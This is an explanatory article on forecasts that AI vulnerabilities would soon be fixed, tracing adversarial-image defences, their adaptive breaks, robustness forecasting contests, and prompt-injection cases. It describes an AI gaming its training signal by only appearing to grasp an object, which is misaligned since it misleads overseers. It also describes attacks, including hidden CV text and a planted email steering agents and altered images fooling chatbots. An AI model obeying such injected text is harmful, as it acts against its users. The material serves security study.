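# Predictions that AI vulnerabilities would soon be fixed, and how they turned out

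## What "fixed soon" can mean

Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and some of their failures have no close counterpart in ordinary software. An image classifier that labels nine in ten photographs correctly may mislabel one it had labeled correctly after a change too small for a person to see, an effect that Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. Since then, researchers, company leaders and forecasters have often called newly found failures engineering problems that would soon be fixed. Some of them were right, but checking which ones takes care because people have used "fixed" to mean quite different outcomes.

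### Four failures

Most of the predictions concern four kinds of failure. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change may be a faint pattern spread over the pixels of a photograph, or something much cruder, such as a written label. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, can misname an object if someone sticks the name of something else on it. The research nonprofit FAR AI presents this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) as an exploit that requires no code.

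A jailbreak is a way for a user to make a model give help that its developer meant it to refuse. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear when told to. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an account from The Economist that classifies the episode as prompt injection. The two terms are easily confused, but they differ in who attacks whom. At DPD the users themselves manipulated the chatbot, which makes the episode closer to a jailbreak.

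In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

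Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal or test without doing the task its developers meant, needs no attacker. FAR AI mentions a system, trained using human judgement, that appeared to grasp an object but was not grasping it. FAR AI connects this failure with the others. When one model learns by maximising the score that a second model gives it, it can raise its score by exploiting any weakness in the second model, so training itself exploits weaknesses as an attacker would.

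### Four promises

A prediction that one of these failures will be fixed may mean that developers will block a particular exploit, or that the failure will become rare in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause it. A stronger claim is that causing it on purpose will require substantial resources. The strongest is that nobody will be able to cause it at all.

Fixes fall into three kinds. An exploit fix stops one known attack or one known instance of a failure. A mitigation makes a failure rarer or harder to cause but doesn't eliminate it. A class fix stops a whole kind of failure, including instances nobody has seen yet, so it is the only kind that can fulfil a prediction that a failure will become "impossible".

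An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. A travel assistant reads hotel reviews and recommends places to stay. The owner of a bad hotel posts a review with instructions to the assistant hidden in white text on a white background, and the assistant starts recommending the hotel. The developer then strips invisible text from every page before the model reads it, and the white-text trick never works again. Nearly all travellers use pages that nobody has tampered with, so perhaps one booking in a million goes wrong. The owner, who needed five minutes for the first attack, spends a weekend trying visible sentences and finds one that works. If the developer now announces that the problem is fixed, the claim is true if it means that the white-text trick no longer works, that ordinary travellers are rarely affected, or that an attack takes longer than it did, but false if it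 means that a review can no longer steer the assistant.

Announcements sometimes report a fix for a specific attack while saying that the general problem will probably remain. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found against its browser agent. A planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack to harden the product, and in the same post called prompt injection "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind the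 word "impossible" concerned jailbreaks, and that models with a different architecture might escape the problem. The objection is fair, because the claim that nobody can ever fix prompt injection is also a prediction and needs its own argument.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show mathematically why both halves can be true. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the developer repairs them in order, one per round, without ever undoing a repair. Every attack eventually stops working for good, but some attacks still work after any given round. In their theorem, discovery is random instead. The theorem assumes that every open attack keeps some chance of discovery in each round, that every discovered attack gets a working repair, and that later updates preserve earlier repairs. Each attack is then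 eventually closed with probability 1, though there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

On a finite list the developer does eventually finish. If there are N attacks and each open one has at least a chance ε of discovery per round, the probability that any remains open after t rounds is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

If each of 1,000 attacks has a 1% chance of being found and fixed in each round of testing, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that all are fixed. For a million attacks, the figure rises only to about 1,680, provided each attack still has a 1% chance. But if testers find only ten of the million attacks per round, the average chance falls to one in 100,000, and the same calculation gives about 1.7 million rounds. Even if testers never found the same attack twice, fixing ten per round would take 100,000 rounds. Long lists therefore call for repairs that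 fix many related attacks at once.

The assumptions can also fail. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's earlier protection. They also point out that longer inputs allow attacks that were impossible under the old length limit.

### Is 99% a fix?

People who argue with Willison about prompt injection tend to say that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worth having, since no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) replied in June that some fixes are perfect. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection (an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command), work every time if programmers apply them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and restore full protection. If they worked only 99% of the time, Willison argues, nothing people do online with such databases would be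 safe. He made a version of this argument in September 2022, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) makes a respectable case for the other side. In it, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products before outsiders do, wrote that every system remains open to human error and to attackers with enough resources. Operational security therefore aims to make an attack cost more than it brings in. On this view, prompt injections will "eventually" be largely contained but not eliminated, as layered defences have done with buffer overflows, a type of memory bug that was a serious problem in the early 2000s.

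The Economist similarly argued that AI engineers should copy the Victorians, who could not trust their iron and so overbuilt their bridges. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, accepts the comparison for software in general but rejects it for security. If 1% of attacks get through, he says, an attacker will find one of them. The objection seems right, because safety margins work well against random faults but much less well against someone looking for a weak point.

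Much depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99.3% chance in 500. The chance passes 50% at the 69th try. To keep the total risk over 500 tries to 1%, the defender would need to reduce the success rate to about one in 50,000 per try.

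Real attempts are not independent, and the resulting error in the formula can be measured. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for its Claude Opus 5 model that give rates both per attempt and over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports similar figures for an older model. In the table, the column for independent tries comes from the formula above.

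| Prompt injection test | Success per try | Tries | If tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, probably because the success rate varies from target to target. An average rate of 1% could mean that every target gives way once in a hundred tries. It could also mean that one target in a hundred gives way every time and the others never do, so five hundred tries at one of the others would achieve nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between, and any such variation makes the average risk over many tries lower than the average rate suggests.

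Other factors push the risk back up. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the fiftieth try than on the first. The tries can also reach different victims, since, as Anthropic notes, one malicious passage on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. But repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection. The 63% and the 99.3% therefore illustrate how small risks accumulate and are not estimates for any real product. Even so, a rate that seems negligible can matter, as attacks succeeded in about a third of the scenarios despite a rate of 0.56%.

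Whether 99% is enough depends on what a single successful attack can do. It would have been plenty for DPD's chatbot. For an agent that can read its owner's mail and send money, Willison has the stronger argument unless something outside the model limits the damage.

### Two meanings of "solved"

"Solved" is as vague as "fixed", but some people have defined it. In 2023, FAR AI said adversarial robustness would count as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which it intended as a low bar. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could permanently trick a system into handing over 10% more in every trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, so long as no lasting harm followed and the attacker eventually ran out of tricks. Even so, FAR AI put only a 20% probability on the problem being solved before transformative AI arrives, 45%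 on it being solved afterwards, and 35% on it never being solved.

A formal guarantee is a proof that no input in a stated set can make the system fail. Exhaustive search provides one for tic-tac-toe, because a program can check every line of play and never lose. The proofs for image classifiers are partial. A 2022 method called DensePure could certify its answer on 77.8% of test images against any change below a small fixed size. The figure fell to 54.6% for changes up to three times that size, which are still invisible to a person.

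Neither definition implies the other. FAR AI's test could be met even if classifiers were still widely fooled, as long as nothing catastrophic depended on them. A classifier proven robust to tiny pixel changes could still fail when someone rotates the picture, because the proof doesn't cover rotation.

Formal guarantees are even harder to give for language models, because a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure, and that even the older, exactly stated problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved. Microsoft's red team cites a more discouraging theoretical result: if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. This rules out one kind of guarantee for the model alone, but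 leaves open what the software around it might guarantee.

### The choice of cases

The nine cases that follow are failures about which someone made a public forecast, or something close to one, and for which later tests give at least some basis for judging it. They are not a random sample, since there is no register of predictions to draw one from. One of the nine collects exploits that developers closed for good, to balance the others.

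Few of the predictions included a date. Microsoft's prediction used the word "eventually", so it can never be proven false. Apart from a handful of forecasts about robustness, hardly anyone wrote down in advance what would show a prediction to be right or wrong. Predictions with a year are the easiest to score, so they weigh heavily in the record, and the people who made them may well have been bolder than their colleagues.

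Many other predictions were never stated. FAR AI reports that the safety community often assumed robustness would arrive naturally as systems grew more capable, but this forecast has no specific author or statement to quote. A paper that presents a defence implies that the defence will hold, and a company that lets an agent read strangers' emails implies that it finds the risk tolerable. Treating these as predictions takes interpretation and can easily be unfair, because the researchers may have claimed only that their defence beat the attacks they tested.

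People also remember failures more than successes. They quote a confident forecast for years after it goes wrong, but rarely mention an exploit that was patched and never revived. Unreported jailbreaks create some bias in the other direction, because each one makes a defence look sounder than it is. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered how many such jailbreaks there are.

Counting hits and misses across these nine cases would therefore give a poor estimate of how often such predictions come true. The way the cases were selected matters less for comparisons of what exactly someone promised, what developers then changed, and how hard anyone tried to break the result.

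## Adversarial images: a decade of announced defences

Researchers have spent longer trying to fix adversarial images than any other failure covered here, and anyone with the code can test a proposed fix within days. Even so, many defences that looked excellent in their own papers failed soon afterwards.

### How an attacker computes one

A classifier uses a large set of internal numbers, θ, to turn the pixels of an image into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the loss, J(θ, x, y), which is small when the network confidently gives image x its correct label y. At each step, a computer works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each internal number rose slightly, and then shifts every number in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the internal numbers fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the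 pixels, and shifts the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss. A limit ε on how much any pixel may change keeps the alteration hard to see.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial images by a slow search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. One of their networks still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the images also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, so an attacker can make an adversarial image using one network and use it against another.

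A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each component is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. In their best-known example, changing each pixel by the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file made a network mislabel a panda.

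A made-up classifier shows why such small changes add up. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. It sums the results to get a score and labels the image "panda" if the score is above zero. Suppose one photograph scores 5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.007 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0007, but together they lower it by 7, to −2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.07. In general, the attack moves the score by εmn, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

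Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like this simple sum for one step to fool them. But a single step is a crude attack. According to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, it produced error rates of 63–69% on a large photograph collection, and allowing pixel changes sixteen times as large made little difference. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one do much better.

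Researchers were hopeful at first. Goodfellow and colleagues saw "the knowledge of this flaw as an opportunity to fix it". OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described the flaw as a safety problem that "can be addressed in the short term", but added in the same sentence that a fix would need serious research. "Addressed" may have meant only that people could usefully start work on the problem.

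### Defensive distillation

By then one celebrated fix had already failed. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training two networks, one after the other. A classifier's last step, called softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities. When training the first network, they divided the scores by a "temperature" of up to 100 before this step, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They then trained the second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, and ran it with the temperature set back to 1.

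"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of its test attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network's gradients also shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and the paper concluded that the network had become smoother and so harder to push into a wrong answer.

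In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found a more mundane reason why the defence had appeared to work. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 (a "temperature" of 100) learns to produce much larger scores. On their measure, the average size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, the winning label is so far ahead that its probability stays at practically 1 whatever happens to a single pixel. A lead of only 69 points shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰. The gradient was therefore too small to guide the attack, although images that the network would misclassify were as close to the original as before.

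Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before taking the gradient and made two other minor changes. Their attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had provided no protection. That same month, July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the one-step attack. This was probably true but of little help, since the one-step attack relies on the gradient that distillation had flattened. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

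The original test was misleading because it used an attack that predated the defence. Carlini and Wagner ran an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. They advised that when an attack fails, people should find out why.

### The stop-sign dispute

Other researchers had meanwhile shown that an adversarial picture could still work after being printed and photographed with a phone, and attention turned to driverless cars. On 12 July 2017 four researchers at the University of Illinois objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. The title of their paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), was much bolder than the text, which covered "current constructions" of the attack and concluded that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. They asked whether anyone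 could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they saw "a good prospect" that adversarial examples would shrink to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The researchers printed altered stop signs, photographed them from two distances, and ran YOLO, a standard program for finding and labelling objects in a scene. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, which the researchers took as evidence that distance destroys the attack. But YOLO was already missing nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. The road test was more convincing. As the researchers drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen, YOLO rarely went wrong, and in one case it mistook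 a sign for a sports ball in only two frames.

In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow said that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Papernot said that a better attacker would craft a pattern to work at different angles.

OpenAI published one on 17 July. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), Athalye accepted the Illinois group's observation and even sharpened it: enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to bring back the right label. He then gave the attack a different goal. In its simplest form, the attacker looks for a change δ that raises the average loss over many random views:

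$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J(\theta,\ t(x+\delta),\ y)\big]$$

Each t is a random zoom, rotation or shift, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The classifier still labelled the new cat image a "desktop computer" in all these views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) followed a week later.

OpenAI had fooled a classifier with a picture of a cat, which didn't show that a car could be fooled. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They argued that a detector has to find a sign before labelling it, and that it draws its box around the sign imprecisely, which shifts and rescales any pattern on it. They ran two standard detectors on stop signs that another team had built to fool classifiers, and both detected them about as well as real signs. They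 wrote that there was "no evidence" that a pattern able to fool a detector existed.

Two months later, three of the same four researchers built adversarial examples that fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that the patterns needed large, obvious changes to the stop sign. One detector found a real stop sign in 74% of video frames and the most extreme printed pattern in 37%. A milder pattern had no visible effect, and small stickers mostly failed. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes another team's more successful stickers, which made YOLO miss a real stop sign in almost every frame as the distance and angle changed.

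The July paper was therefore right about the attacks it tested, but its title, at least, wrongly suggested that these were the attacks to worry about. Forsyth, who co-wrote it, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

A small experiment in the December paper also explains much of what happened to other defences. Blurring or resampling the image restored detection in all ten cases where the attack was a faint pattern made for one photograph. Against a pattern built to work across views, resampling raised detection only from 1 of 110 images to 8. Testing on the first kind of attack alone would therefore have made image cleaning look completely successful.

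### Ten detectors, nine defences and thirteen more

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these schemes against attackers who knew nothing about the scheme, knew its design, or knew everything about it. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against attackers unaware of them. Against fully informed attackers, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

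One scheme gave a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. Attackers who did know could treat the eleventh label as one more answer to avoid, which worked every time and required changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. The scheme also did worse on CIFAR-10 than on the MNIST digits. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of unmodified images.

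In February 2018 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gave a name to what had gone wrong with distillation and many of its successors. It examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and got round seven of them before the conference had even met. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples themselves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which this happens, and attackers have an answer to each:

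- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value alone, so the gradient is zero. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the network but ignores it when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence resizes the image at random, say, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages over many random draws, as Athalye did with the cat.
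- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence feeds the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient fades to nothing or blows up along the way. The attacker restates the problem so that the search can skip the chain.

When a standard attack finds no adversarial example, there may be none nearby, or the attack may lack a useful gradient to guide its search. Both cases produce the same high robustness score in a results table. Researchers can distinguish them with an adaptive attack, which restores a useful gradient and then searches again.

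By 2020 researchers knew they should run adaptive attacks, and many did. Florian Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke thirteen more published defences that year. Most of the designers had tried to attack their own work, but had targeted only one part of the defence or built an elaborate attack where a simple one would have succeeded. Researchers may find it hard to keep trying to break a defence they hope to publish. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

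In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. Its classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is presumably changing the images in the wrong direction, so he changed one character of the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

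Defences for text show the same gap. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested their own defence against planted false documents. It cut the success rate of a fixed attack to 1%, but an adaptive attack succeeded 62% of the time.

### What survived, and what it costs

One approach has held up through all of this. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the results:

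$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has two nested parts. The inner part finds the change δ that most raises the network's loss without moving any pixel by more than ε, and the outer part adjusts the network to lower that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version in 2014 with a one-step attack, which cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attackers responded with many-step attacks. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a many-step attack in training, and theirs was one of the two ICLR 2018 defences that remained unbroken.

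Adversarial training takes much more computation than normal training. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Madry's network classified about 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for a normally trained network. Under attack, Madry's network got only about 46% right. The protection covers the kind and size of change used in training and isn't guaranteed to extend to others.

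Progress since then has been slow. Carlini showed a graph of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, meaning the share of images a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack allowed. In 2020, the trend suggested that accuracy would reach roughly 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off. He said the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem", a remark that Willison (2024) passed on to a wider audience that September. Carlini acknowledged that the task may have been too hard as posed, since it gives the attacker full access to the network and control of every pixel.

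Others put their hopes in proof. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) suggested that tools for verifying models could help defenders "eventually gain a fundamental advantage" and end the arms race. One family of methods tracks every possible effect of a small change through each layer of a network, which becomes too costly for large ones. Randomized smoothing is more practical. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and takes the most common answer. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small change to the original can overturn it. The guaranteed radius is

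$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\Big),$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₀ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the vote, p₁ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, then at 99.9% confidence that label's true share is at least 93.3% and the radius is about 0.375. If 10,000 copies all agree, the share is at least 99.93% and the radius is about 0.80, so a hundred times as much computing roughly doubles the guaranteed radius. A radius of 0.80 allows all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to change at once, each by less than four of the 255 brightness steps. Stronger noise would widen the radius but reduce accuracy, because it makes the picture harder to recognise.

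The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a certificate guarantees only that the label will not change within the radius, not that the label is right. A program that labelled every image "panda" would get a certificate for each one, and an image that someone has already tampered with can get one too. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, which makes them easier to find. They worry that a developer who trusts the word "guaranteed" may skip other precautions.

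### Quiet roads and credulous chatbots

The optimists of 2017 were partly right, because the attacks on cars that people feared have stayed rare. When researchers first showed that printed adversarial pictures work, Goodfellow told Popular Science (*Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*) that he knew of no such attack in the wild. Nearly a decade later, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples had "mostly remained a theoretical curiosity", which is very close to what Lu and colleagues had predicted.

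The reason seems to be that attackers lack motive more than means. Zhang and colleagues note that cruder tricks often achieve the same result, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag. Cars also misread unaltered signs. Quartz mentions a Tesla that mistook a highway junction sign for a 105 mph speed limit. So the forecast about practical harm has held up fairly well on the roads, though not because of any defence.

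Finding flaws in defences has become routine enough to serve as a test for AI systems. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and the best result on real code was 21%. These figures mostly measure how well the models of early 2025 coped with messy code, rather than how strong the defences are, and models have improved a lot since. While building the benchmark, the team could get the code from only 46 of 211 papers to run after a few hours' effort on each, so many published claims of robustness are hard for anyone to check.

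Attackers had no motive to fool cars, but they do have one to fool chatbots that accept images. Zhang and colleagues altered pictures so that publicly available versions of CLIP would misidentify them, then showed the same pictures to commercial models whose inner workings they could not access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept sexual images they should have rejected, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. In other demonstrations, a model described a drug that causes birth defects as safe to take in pregnancy, and a shopping assistant recommended whichever watch the attacker had picked.

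The team deliberately used old methods, the basic one dating from 2016, so its success rates are closer to the minimum that attackers could achieve against those models than to the maximum. An altered picture won't make a model with access to the news report that a living celebrity died today if the user asks directly who has died. But while it hardly matters that a change to a road sign is invisible, it matters a great deal when someone asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine, because the user can't see that the model is responding to a different picture. Training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model is answering honestly about the wrong image.

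## What forecasters predicted for robustness

The optimists of 2014 and 2017 gave no figures that anyone could check later. In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to provide some by answering six questions on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Steinhardt discussed the answers that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on the blog Bounded Regret. Two questions concerned geopolitics. The other four each covered a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, and forecasters predicted the best score that any system would have reached on it by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

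### The Hypermind contest

One of the four benchmarks was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which researchers had tested many defences. The other three measured ability on competition mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level (MMLU), and video recognition (Something Something v2).

The 60 to 70 participants gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check how close their best guess was and whether the result fell inside the range they had considered 90% likely. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, or about $20 per person for each year's question. The first results arrived after eleven months.

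| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt found the last row somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming more capable quickly but safer only slowly. One benchmark and a miss of under four points are weak evidence for that conclusion. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, but they had thought the robustness result reasonably possible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions, so part of the surprise on the other benchmarks may be an artefact of this limit.

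The MATH result also depended on timing. Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts fell due, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the MATH score would have fallen short of its forecast too, and forecasters would have overestimated progress on two benchmarks and underestimated it on two.

In another way, though, the 3.8 points make the robustness result look better than it was. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, dates its 66.56% entry to March 2021, several months before Steinhardt published the forecasts, and lists nothing better until 2023. The forecasters expected the record to rise by almost four points in the first year, and it didn't rise at all. They had some reason to expect a rise, because the record had gained about seven points between 2019 and March 2021.

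### Whose attack counts

Whether a forecast of robust accuracy comes true depends on which attack is used to measure it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) created the *RobustBench* leaderboard to track real progress. They test every network against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that may change each colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The leaderboard generally excludes defences that rely on randomness or leave the attacker without a usable gradient. Since designers can tune a defence to beat any fixed test, Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to attack the listed networks in other ways, and the leaderboard reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

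These outside attacks have mattered most for defences that add a component to a network someone else has already trained. Three such additions appear near the top of the leaderboard:

| Addition | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
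| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Each addition seemed to improve the network until someone tried a stronger attack. The network with the addition then scored lower than the original network had. In the first case, the attackers computed altered images on the original network and used them against the new one. In the other two, they bypassed the added step much as attackers had bypassed shattered gradients in 2018.

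The two measurements of the same defence differ by 2 to 7 points, so the choice of attack can change a score by as much as the forecast's error. Stable Neural ODE's 71.28% under AutoAttack alone would have exceeded the 2022 forecast.

### After 2022

Scores on MATH and MMLU continued to exceed the 2021 forecasts. The participants had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), reported June 2023 scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, so the best systems had passed the 2025 forecast for MATH two years early. Robust accuracy did not reach its 2022 forecast until 2023, when it was 70.69%.

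The second review scored only MATH and MMLU, so it didn't test robustness forecasts again. It did show that the forecasters had trouble learning from their first mistake. In August 2022, after seeing the first results, the Hypermind participants again forecast far too low a score on MMLU, although the MATH result now fell within their range. Steinhardt's personal forecast, registered that summer, was more accurate, with both results close to the middle of the predicted range.

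Other forecasters made similar errors about capabilities. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They revised this after learning of Minerva. AI experts gave higher estimates on MATH, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the tournament's experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, covering several kinds of risk.

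Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the robustness record again, to 73.71%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using a large network and 300 million synthetic training images. That was still the best figure on RobustBench in April 2026. The record had risen by about seven points in the five years after March 2021, with no gain after 2024. It had risen by more than 22 points between Madry's network, which scores 44.04% under the leaderboard's attacks, and the March 2021 entry.

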